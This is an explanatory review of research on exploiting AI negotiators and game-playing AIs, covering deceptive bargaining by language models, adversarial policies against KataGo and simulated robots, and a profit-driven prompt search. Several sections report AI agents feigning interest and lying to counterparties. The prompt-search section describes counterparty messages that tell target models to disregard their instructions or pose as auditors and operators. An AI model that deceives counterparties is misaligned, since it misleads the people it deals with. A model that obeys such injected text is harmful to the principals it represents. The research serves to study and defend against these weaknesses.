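A person who hears the same demand three times may get annoyed, or conclude that the other side will never move, and walk away. Lewis and colleagues had told their human testers that they were negotiating with other humans, and few seemed to notice that they weren't. The stakes may also have been too low to keep them negotiating. If the testers were paid on the same terms as the workers who supplied the training data, they lost points but no money by refusing a poor deal, because only maximal scores earned a bonus. A buyer who needed the goods might have tolerated more repeated demands.

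Repeating a request did sometimes work on people. In another published dialogue, the agent asked for a book and a hat, and the person refused. The agent then asked for the same two items in different words and got them, while the person took three balls worth 6 points.

The agents had a second habit that worked better on the frozen model than on people. They would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human data, messages that start this way usually come near the end of a dialogue, and the other side rarely keeps bargaining after them. A model that imitates the data would then be likely to stop bargaining too.

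### What happens when the practice partner can refuse

Six years later, Chawla, Wu and colleagues at the University of Southern California returned to the same game and the same kind of model in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023). They traced the problem to the data. Because about 80% of the human dialogues end in agreement, a model that imitates them tends to accept a deal regardless of its value. In one example, the frozen model agreed to a split that gave it 0 points and the trained agent 8. The trained agent had little chance to learn that a partner might walk away. When two copies of it negotiated with each other, both kept repeating what they wanted.

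They then trained a new agent with the same selfish reward, but its frozen partner was now the stubborn agent that the standard method had produced. A dialogue that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, and both sides scored zero. Each agent then negotiated with about 100 people.

| Frozen partner in training | Agent's average | Person's average | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
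| Stubborn agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |

People scored more and negotiations broke down less often. These changes are clearer than the difference between the two agents' own scores, which is too small to be reliable. Both agents had trained against a partner that never changed, so freezing alone doesn't explain the original agent's behaviour. It also mattered that the frozen partner almost always gave in. A counterparty trained against a target that walks away would have more reason to make concessions.

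Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent against a variety of partners, which might have taught it when to push and when to yield, but the training was unstable. The problem of training against a fixed partner persists with newer technology. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a current language model on this game against a frozen partner. Its agreement rate fell from 89.7% with that partner to 79.4% and 59.6% with two models it had not trained against.

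### Measuring deception in the same game

The 2017 experiment did not count how often agents feigned interest. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure deception in the same game, using about 3,400 dialogues between language models. They also studied three other tasks, in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, and a charity worker asks for a donation. They used older models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, and in the main comparison none had been trained against its partner.

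Their preferred measure, belief misalignment, tracks what the listener believes. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs at the start and at the end, and a formula compares both with the truth:

belief misalignment = (error at the end − error at the start) ÷ number of messages from the speaker

Suppose a buyer starts out wrong about one fact concerning a house. After four messages from the seller, the buyer is wrong about three. The score is (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the buyer ends up better informed, the score is negative.

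Belief misalignment can detect deception that involves no false statement. In one sample dialogue, a sales agent lets a customer believe that a laptop has a touchscreen by praising its "responsive panel". A count of deceptive messages gives this dialogue a score of zero, but its belief misalignment is high. Asking for worthless books can also deceive without a false statement, because a request is neither true nor false. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with any of four other measures (0.58 to 0.74).

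In the negotiation game, a language model acting as judge flagged about 40% of the speakers' messages as deceptive, the highest share in any of the four tasks, but belief misalignment was the lowest of the four, at 0.36. Abdulhai and colleagues think that most of the models were bad at the game and gave literal answers. The models also reached a deal in 99.8% of dialogues, compared with 80.1% for the people in the 2017 data.

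The figure of 0.36 is hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. On the house-showing task, the original scores mostly lay between −1 and 0.5. If they rescaled that range linearly, a listener whose beliefs became neither more nor less accurate would score about 0.67, and a lower score would mean that the listener's beliefs had become more accurate. The scores can still be used to rank models on the same task, but they don't measure how often a model deceives.

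Telling the models to be honest did not help in the negotiation game. All seven models given this instruction scored higher on belief misalignment than they did without it, though some only slightly. The effect of telling a model to lie is less clear. GPT-4o-mini's score changed by more than 0.6 according to the main text, but the detailed results list 0.48 without the instruction and 0.47 with it.

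Newer models also lie when they bargain, though often less when there are several issues to trade. *PieArena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% in deals over several issues and 46.8% in deals over one. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 23.3% and 50.4%. Counting lies could understate deception in deals over several issues, where a negotiator can mislead by asking for things it doesn't want.

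Abdulhai and colleagues reduced deception through training. They used reinforcement learning to penalise a small Llama model for belief misalignment over whole conversations. The trained model's misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard chat version, which is the 77.6% reduction they report. They did this only on the house-showing task, so the result may not hold for dividing books and hats. The honest seller also earned a lower task reward, 0.40 against 0.53, although results varied widely between dialogues. A firm might accept a lower reward to make its own agent more honest, but a counterparty trained purely for profit would have no penalty for belief misalignment in its reward.

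## Trained opponents that defeat stronger game-playing systems

The frozen model in the 2017 experiment was a poor negotiator, so it is not very surprising that an agent trained against it beat it. A strong target might be harder to beat. Researchers have tested this mostly in competitive games, where a target's strength is easy to establish and self-play has already given it millions of hard matches. They found that a very weak player can reliably beat a very strong one if it has trained against that one opponent.

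### Robots that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete one-on-one. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. In others, the robots contest penalty kicks or wrestle. The robots had trained by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps.

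Gleave and colleagues froze each target, because operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then stop changing it. They trained an opponent from scratch against each target for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the target's own training. The opponent could observe the target's actions but not its weights, and its only reward came at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

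The new blocker learned to drop to the ground and lie in a contorted position rather than block, and the runner fell over although nothing had touched it. This blocker won 86% of its matches, while an ordinary blocker won 47%.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a constant value typical of the start of a match. The table shows how often the blocker won.

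| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Blocker trained against this runner | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see the blocker, it did worse against an ordinary one, as expected, but became almost unbeatable against the trained one. The trained blocker was hardly in the runner's way, so it must have been winning through what the runner saw. An ideal reasoner is never worse off with more information, because it can always ignore it, but this runner had not learned to ignore a blocker lying on the floor.

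Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of matches in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. Training must have found particular contortions that disrupted it.

The attack was less successful in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the opponents trained against two other targets won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did much worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the target sees only 15 numbers describing a four-legged opponent's pose, compared with 24 for a humanoid, which leaves less to manipulate. But four legs are also steadier than two, which could also explain the result.

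Retraining the runner against the trained blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner. The new blocker won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, this time by tripping the runner.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

Unlike these robots, which were good for their time, the best Go programs are superhuman. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

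In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. With the network alone, KataGo plays like a weak professional. Normally it also searches, exploring possible continuations before choosing a move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines. The team estimates that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits per move.

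The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. In the games themselves, the attacker made only legal moves.

Go programs usually learn by self-play, but this attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started with random weights and was far smaller than KataGo's.

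The attacker also searched, using 600 visits per move. It predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, much as the planning agent in the 2017 experiment predicted its partner with an identical model. Ordinary search would have used the attacker's network for these predictions, which would have been a mistake because KataGo plays so differently. Using KataGo's network alone is a shortcut that ignores KataGo's own search. A more exact version reruns that whole search for every predicted reply, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, and the shortcut usually worked well enough.

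A player with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, which gives it little to learn from. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. KataGo's developers publish old versions of its network, so the attacker could start against a weak one and move to the next once it won more than half its games. After it could beat the newest network without search, the team gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attacker needed 200 million training steps to beat KataGo reliably without search, and another 300 million to beat it at 4,096 visits.

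### The pass trick

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones would be captured if play continued, and remove them. Computer rules instead remove only stones that are certain to be captured however either side plays, and they award an empty area to a player only if no enemy stone borders it.

The team's first attacker secured one corner and let KataGo spread across the rest of the board. It left a few stray stones in KataGo's area, which any human would have considered dead, and then passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. The attacker scored its corner, but KataGo scored nothing for most of the empty space around its own stones because the stray stones bordered that space. KataGo could have won easily by capturing them before passing.

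This attacker won 99.9% of 1,048 games against the newest KataGo network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move in every game, but it lost 247 of them. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before losing by 86 points.

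This exploit relies on a real mistake by KataGo, although, like the exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in AlphaZero, it concerns when to stop playing more than how to play. Gleave, McLean and colleagues report that some Go players doubted the exploit was real because it works only under computer scoring. But KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any others, and the team had switched off the features that make it play more like a person.

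The attacker was also fragile. With 8 visits per move, KataGo cut the attacker's win rate to 15%, and with 32 visits KataGo lost no games. The team also wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But the rule created a new weakness, which another attacker learned to exploit by steering the patched program into positions where it should pass because every other move gives away stones.

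### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a far more serious attack. The new attacker starts a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker encircles the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which is enough to win a game it would otherwise have lost.

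In one game that the team analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
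| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so few people would run KataGo at that strength. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

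More search helps KataGo, but not enough to protect it. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of ten losing positions taken from games at about 1,600 visits. In five positions from games lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The fully trained attacker also seems to have learned to set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the ring was beyond saving an average of 8.4 moves before capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier attacker facing much less search.

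Training the cyclic attack took about a million games, compared with 92,000 for the pass trick, and 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version trained with about half that compute already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighbouring points, so a simple way for it to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works on a line of stones, even a branching one, but on a ring the total can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties several times and greatly overestimates the group's safety. Large endangered rings probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training hardly ever penalised this method. Wu was more than 70% confident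 that this explanation is broadly right.

Part of this explanation is well supported. Changing a single stone to break the ring often corrects KataGo's misjudgement, even when the change doesn't affect who is winning. It is less clear that the neighbour-to-neighbour design is to blame. The team later trained a Go program built on a transformer, a type of network in which any point can exchange information directly with any other. *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, reports that this program was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The rarity of rings in the training games may therefore matter more than the type of network.

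The frozen 2017 negotiator may have failed in a similar way when an agent wrote "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, a sequence that was rare in the negotiator's training data.

### Beating the champion and losing to beginners

Neither attacker can play Go well. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the pass attacker by more than 250, according to the team's published records, *Human games*. The cyclic attacker also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, where it ranked at about novice level. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, which put it at some disadvantage against people, though the team doubts that better predictions would have helped much.

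KataGo beats the best professionals, novices beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Game theorists call such a relationship intransitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the usual example. Researchers had argued that real games such as Go become less intransitive as players improve. If so, a program that beats all the strongest players should rarely lose to the weakest. A firm that tests its negotiating agent only against skilled bargainers makes the same assumption, and it might leave out an opponent that can exploit the agent because that opponent does badly against everyone else.

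Wang, Gleave and colleagues used the intransitive pattern to show that they had found an attack. If the attacker had also beaten strong human players, it could have been just a better Go program, trained more efficiently. The pass attacker also became specialised to one version of KataGo. It started training against an older version, but its win rate against that version fell to about 22% as it adapted to the newest one.

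Trained opponents have also defeated strong agents in games other than Go, though Go may be unusually easy to attack in this way. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes agents for competitive Pokémon, the best of which won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. A new opponent trained for 3 million steps against any one of the four strongest agents won nearly every game against it. Strong human players also learned to beat the best agent after playing it enough times. Training against varied opponents gives some protection. In the Street Fighter tests of *Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained with two-player methods were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player game, though all of them could still be exploited.

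### Reusing the attack on other programs

The team also tried the cyclic attacker on two other superhuman programs, without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the attacker was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Wu tested both programs on positions with rings and found that they misjudged those positions as badly as KataGo did. He thinks an attacker trained directly against either program would probably win consistently.

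A person used the same attack more successfully than the attacking program did. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, ranks one level below the top amateur grade, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, he won 14 of 15. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat that program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would beat practically anyone.

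Other players have since beaten several more programs using circular groups. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker but not a re-optimised attack. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still names circular groups as a weak point of Go programs.

Pelrine's games matter for bargaining because they show that a tactic can be hard to find but easy to use. The search took a million games, but afterwards a person could learn the result by reading game records. If a counterparty found an equally simple tactic against one negotiating agent, its staff could try it by hand on other firms' agents, and so could anyone they told. Some learned attacks would be harder to pass on, such as the fallen robot's exact contortions, which nobody could easily copy.

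KataGo had also been in public use since 2019, and as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited either weakness before. A negotiating agent that has done well in thousands of deals may have an equally serious weakness that no ordinary customer has come across.

### How far the comparison with bargaining holds

Gleave and colleagues mention negotiation, citing the 2017 experiment, as one use of reinforcement learning in which an attacker could influence an agent only through the attacker's own behaviour. But they tested only zero-sum games, because in a cooperative setting such as driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Negotiation lies between zero-sum games and fully cooperative settings, and it differs from Go in ways that affect a counterparty's chances of exploiting an agent.

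A negotiating agent is probably an easier target than KataGo. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself, and weaknesses that were easy to find tended to disappear because they would have made it lose. Most language models have had no comparable training in bargaining, so they may still have simple weaknesses.

The counterparty also gets more useful feedback than the Go attacker did. The Go attacker could not win until it had trained against a long series of weaker opponents, which were available only because KataGo's old versions were public. A buyer is rewarded for even a slightly better price, so it can start training against the agent it wants to exploit.

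Looking ahead protects a negotiating agent less than it protects KataGo. KataGo's search works from the exact rules and the full board, so it can be wrong only about how good a position is and which moves are worth exploring. A negotiating agent that plans several offers ahead must also estimate what the other side wants. If it bases that estimate on the other side's messages, a counterparty that feigns interest in something will distort the agent's planning as well as its next reply.

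Open language makes an attacker harder to train, but it also makes the target harder to test. A Go player has at most 362 choices per turn, including the pass. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible sequences of 20 words, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A counterparty trained from random weights, as the Go attacker was, would make no progress. It would have to start from a language model that already writes sensible messages, and might then miss exploits that rely on messages too odd for the model to write. But the target has to cope with all those possible messages, and its developers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

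The blindfolded runner suggests that a negotiating agent could resist manipulation through language by ignoring prose. The freight-brokerage system described earlier sets its prices by formula, so a message can change a price only by changing one of the formula's inputs. But the blindfold also made the runner lose more often to an ordinary blocker, and an agent that ignores prose may likewise miss an honest message, such as one about a later delivery date that would suit both sides.

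Private information makes exploitation harder. Suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 50, the buyer values the good at 80, and the buyer makes a single final offer. A buyer who knew the cost would offer exactly that and gain 40 on average. A buyer who doesn't know it does best to offer 50, which the seller always accepts, and gains 30. Keeping the cost secret therefore earns the seller an average of 10 per deal. Secrecy also slows the buyer's learning, because a low price may result from a good tactic or from a seller whose cost happened to be low. The seller loses this protection if its opening price reveals its cost.

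The target can refuse a deal, whereas a Go player who gives up loses. This right to refuse restricts the counterparty, which earns nothing unless the target agrees to something. The Go attacker could play badly for two hundred moves as long as the final capture succeeded, but if a counterparty behaved as strangely, the target or the person supervising it might end the conversation. A counterparty trained to make a profit would also gain nothing from the self-sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues studied.

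Being able to refuse a deal also limits what the target can lose. KataGo could go from near-certain victory to defeat because it misjudged one group. A seller whose software blocks any sale below cost can't lose money on a sale, whatever the counterparty has learned, as long as the software has the right cost and checks every term of the deal. But this block prevents only one kind of mistake, as the rule against early passing did. It wouldn't stop the concessions in the earlier example, because that seller never sells below cost.

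## Searching for instructions that make a counterparty profitable

The program that beat KataGo with the cyclic attack began with random weights and needed about a million games. A counterparty built on a language model can write sensible messages from the start. Its owner can improve it by rewriting its instructions and keeping the versions that earn the most, without the expense of training the model's weights. Wang and colleagues did this in *Profit is the Red Team*, the study that supplied several of the figures in earlier sections. (Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it.)

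### Sixty prompts, ranked by profit

Both players are language models. Each gets a short prompt with the rules, its private value or cost, the format for a formal offer, and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The players alternate for at most ten turns. On each turn a player can send a message, make a formal move, or both. At the end, software calculates each side's surplus.

The search changes the counterparty's prompt over five rounds while the target's prompt stays the same. In each round, it generates three variants of every prompt in its pool, plays each variant against the target, and keeps the four with the highest average surplus. Four prompts with three variants each make 12 candidates a round, or about 60 over the five rounds. At 20 negotiations per candidate, the search would need about 1,200 negotiations, a tiny fraction of the number of games used for the Go attack.

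The search adapts Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding prompts that make a model break its safety rules. The original method uses another language model to judge how well each attempt worked. Wang and colleagues used profit instead, so nobody has to define an attack in advance. The search keeps both good arguments for a lower price and lies about the rules if they are profitable. It requires only the counterparty's earnings, which any real trader knows for its own deals.

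GPT-5.2 played the counterparty every time, even when the target was also GPT-5.2. After each search, it played 20 new negotiations against the target with the original prompt and 20 with the winning prompt.

### Four games and their arithmetic

In the game that Wang and colleagues call ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 and each has a cost of 30. Either player can make proposals, whereas in the classic ultimatum game one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the second game, bilateral trade, a seller with a cost of 40 bargains with a buyer who values the good at 80, and the buyer is the optimised counterparty. In the provision-point game, a shared project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player. Each player privately commits a contribution, and both get their money back if the total falls short of 100.

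In all three games, an agreement creates a surplus of at most 40, so the target has agreed to a loss whenever the counterparty gains more than that.

The fourth game is the auction described earlier, for an item that both bidders value at 30. The bids are secret, but the bidders can exchange messages first.

The table shows the counterparty's average surplus before and after the search.

| Target | Dividing 100 | Sale | Shared project | Auction |
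|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 14.5 → 70.0 | 12.2 → 29.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.0 → 45.5 | 14.49 → 20.49 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 17.25 → 39.0 | 6.8 → 24.05 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 16.0 → 37.75 | 9.15 → 27.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.4 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 19.75 → 30.0 | 4.45 → 27.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.1 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.5 → 31.3 | 7.62 → 16.8 |

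The counterparty's surplus rose in all 24 cases. GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, was the easiest to exploit in every game. The counterparty earned its lowest surplus against GPT-5.2 in three games and its second lowest in the fourth.

### What the averages imply about individual deals

Before the search, players dividing 100 split the surplus almost evenly. Afterwards, the counterparty gained 65.0 against GPT-OSS-120B. The reported confidence interval has zero width, so all 20 negotiations must have ended the same way. The counterparty took 95 and GPT-OSS-120B took 5, leaving GPT-OSS-120B with a loss of 25 after its cost of 30.

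The two sides' averages, compared earlier, imply that GPT-5.2 made a deal in about 13 of its 20 negotiations and lost about 20 per deal, with an average split of roughly 90 to 10. It seems to have done much better if we look only at the counterparty's average of 39.1, which is just under the whole surplus of 40, because that average includes the negotiations that ended without a deal.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many negotiations ended in a deal, so this is an inference, but their confidence interval supports it. Thirteen deals worth about 60 each to the counterparty and seven failures worth nothing would give an interval from about 25 to 53, almost exactly the published one. GPT-5.2 therefore appears to have nearly always either refused to deal or accepted ruinous terms. The refusals protect it less than they might seem to, because the counterparty loses nothing in this game when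 an attempt fails.

In the sale, five of the six averages exceed 40, so those five targets must have sold below cost at least sometimes. If every negotiation closed, GPT-OSS-120B sold for about 20 on average, half what the good cost it. In the shared project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 in all 20 negotiations for something worth 70 to it, and the counterparty paid nothing.

In the auction, the harm to the target is a missed opportunity. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the counterparty must have won nearly every time and paid almost nothing. GPT-OSS-120B would probably have won an item worth 30 by bidding 5.

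### How far to trust the numbers

Most of these gains are too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 negotiations per condition. But all 20 in each condition used the same winning prompt, so they show how reliably that prompt works and provide little evidence of how often a new search would find one as good.

According to the captions, the confidence intervals are for the gain from the search, but they are centred on the final surplus. For GPT-OSS-120B in the first game, the interval runs from 65 to 65, while the gain is 44.5. The intervals therefore seem to describe the average surplus after the search and leave out the uncertainty in the average before it. This omission hardly matters for a gain of 44.5, but it matters more for Qwen3-32B in the auction, where the gain is 6.0 and the interval runs from about 15 to 26.

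Wang and colleagues also excluded negotiations in which the software could not read a player's output as a valid move. This is reasonable because they wanted to measure strategic mistakes, not formatting errors, but some of the winning messages dictate the exact form of the target's reply and might cause such errors. A real trading system might treat an unreadable reply as no deal, worth zero to both sides, in which case excluding these negotiations would overstate what the counterparty earns. They do not report how many they excluded.

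### The same model against opponents that nobody optimised

GPT-5.2 looks far safer in tests with ordinary opponents. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, it was one of three flagship models that never accepted a contract on which one side would lose money. Mid-tier models accepted such contracts in 0.6% of negotiations, and older or weaker models did so in 19.2%.

Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026), in *AREG*, had eight models play one another in a game where one model has ten turns to persuade the other to give up as much of $100 as possible. GPT-5.2 was the best defender, giving away nothing in 65.7% of its games, and no opponent got more than 10% of its money on average.

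Both comparisons are imperfect. Liang and Xu explicitly told their agents to reject loss-making contracts. In the $100 game, the persuader has nothing to offer in return, so the defender can refuse everything without losing anything, whereas a seller that refuses everything earns nothing. Even so, GPT-5.2 went from no loss-making agreements against ordinary opponents to about 13 in 20 against an optimised one. This is strong evidence for Wang and colleagues' main argument that testing an agent against a fixed set of opponents can greatly understate how exploitable it is.

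Another experiment generated unusual tactics without selecting them for profit. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) turned about 2,500 Wikipedia articles on varied subjects into some 30,000 bargaining strategies. Many were absurd, such as citing an invented treaty that caps the price of coffee. A buyer then used them on a seller with ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller and $8 to the buyer.

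GPT-5.1 never sold at a loss in 1,000 negotiations with an ordinary buyer. Against the generated strategies, it sold at a loss 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. Huang and colleagues report a similar pattern for the newer GPT-5.4.

An average of 0.5% could come from one strategy in 200 that works every time, which a buyer could reuse in every later deal with the same frozen seller. It could also come from every strategy working once in 200 attempts, in which case repeating a successful one would gain the buyer very little. Telling these cases apart requires playing the successful strategies again, as the profit-driven search does when it ranks each prompt by its average.

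### Hard bargaining or false instructions

To see what the search had found, Wang and colleagues grouped the counterparties' messages by similar wording and had a language model name the groups. This produced 21 groups across the four games.

Some groups contain ordinary haggling. The counterparty opens with an extreme offer, then presents a short menu of offers that are nearly as extreme. It mentions a better price elsewhere that is about to expire, or keeps asking for the lowest price the target would accept. Other models use some of these tactics without any search for instructions. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented alternative offers when bargaining, most often OpenAI's o4-mini. A few groups contain nothing objectionable, such as a proposal to split everything evenly.

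In other groups, the counterparty makes false claims about the rules or about who is writing. It might misdescribe how the software records an offer, or pose as an auditor who will penalise further haggling.

Wang and colleagues conclude, to their surprise, that the counterparty relied mainly on negotiation tactics and not on prompt injection, which means inserting text into a model's input that the model may mistake for legitimate instructions. Their examples make this conclusion doubtful. They print one sample for each of the 21 groups, and in six the counterparty openly tells the target to disregard its earlier instructions or strategy. Several others imitate notices from whoever runs the system. The four examples they chose for the main text all rest on false claims about the game or its administrators.

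The disagreement is partly about words, because they count "protocol framing" as a negotiation tactic. A salesperson who misstates company policy does something similar. But a message that imitates the operator's instructions exploits a weakness peculiar to language models, which receive their instructions and the counterparty's messages as the same kind of text.

The size of the losses is better evidence of which tactics earned the money than the number of groups, since the groups differ in size and include messages that the counterparty used only occasionally. In the samples from the first game, the ordinary hagglers asked for 50 to 76 of the 100, while the counterparties that made false claims asked for 88 to 95. GPT-OSS-120B's deals all gave the counterparty 95, and GPT-5.2's gave it about 90. A target that understood its payoffs would refuse such terms however hard the counterparty haggled.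 A target is more likely to accept them if it has been misled about what it will receive or whom it must obey. False claims therefore probably account for most of the outright losses, while hard bargaining could explain why a target merely ends up with little or nothing.

The results may not fully apply to deployed agents. Developers already train models to resist injected instructions, and Huang and colleagues mention earlier Microsoft tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injection attacks that worked on smaller models. None of the six targets in the profit-driven study came from Anthropic or Google, so its worst results may not carry over to those companies' models. Many of the false claims also presented the negotiation as a test with its own scoring rules, which was close to the truth. An agent that handles a company's purchasing would have more reason to doubt such claims,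 though a new search might find a lie that suited its situation better.

The evidence on appeals to authority is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that models usually resisted them, along with extreme opening offers and other familiar tactics. Sakhawat and colleagues found that persuaders who claimed authority without proof tended to get less money. These results concern typical appeals to authority, and a search that keeps the best of 60 prompts can succeed even if most such appeals fail.

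### Why extreme offers work on language models

Anchoring is the tendency for the first number in a negotiation to pull the final price towards it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in simulated sales of 161 items from Craigslist, a classified ads website. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price, without specifying a number. In another, they also warned the buyer that the seller would do this.

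In one example, a seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment and the buyer hoped to pay $1,530. They settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and at $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

The table shows the buyers' average scores, where 1 means paying the buyer's target price and 0 means paying the highest price the researchers considered acceptable. The buyers did not know that limit, so a negative score means they agreed to a bad price, not that they broke a rule.

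| Buyer | Ordinary seller | High opening offer | High opening offer, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The warning barely helped GPT-4o, but it fully restored the score of QwQ, a version of Qwen2.5 trained to reason at length before answering. All four models are old, and newer ones usually reason before they answer, so the effect may be weaker today. GPT-4o also tended to misjudge its own results. In 32 of 50 pairs of negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, the buyer was more satisfied after paying the higher price, probably because it had talked the seller down from a higher starting price. An operator that asked this agent how well it was negotiating would get a misleading answer.

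Language models also concede too readily. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour, and the two sides had different priorities. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted.

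The sellers did not use this summary to trade things they cared little about for things they wanted, as a good negotiator could. On a scale from 0 for no deal to 1 for a perfect deal, sellers averaged 0.40 with the summary and 0.45 without it. That drop is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the summary helped them. When the seller had the summary, the buyer's average rose from 0.65 to 0.72, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%.

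The sellers' written reasoning usually identified the buyer's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation, but the sellers then gave the buyer what it wanted and asked for little in return. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

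The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A negotiator can exploit this by opening with an extreme price, without knowing anything about the other side.

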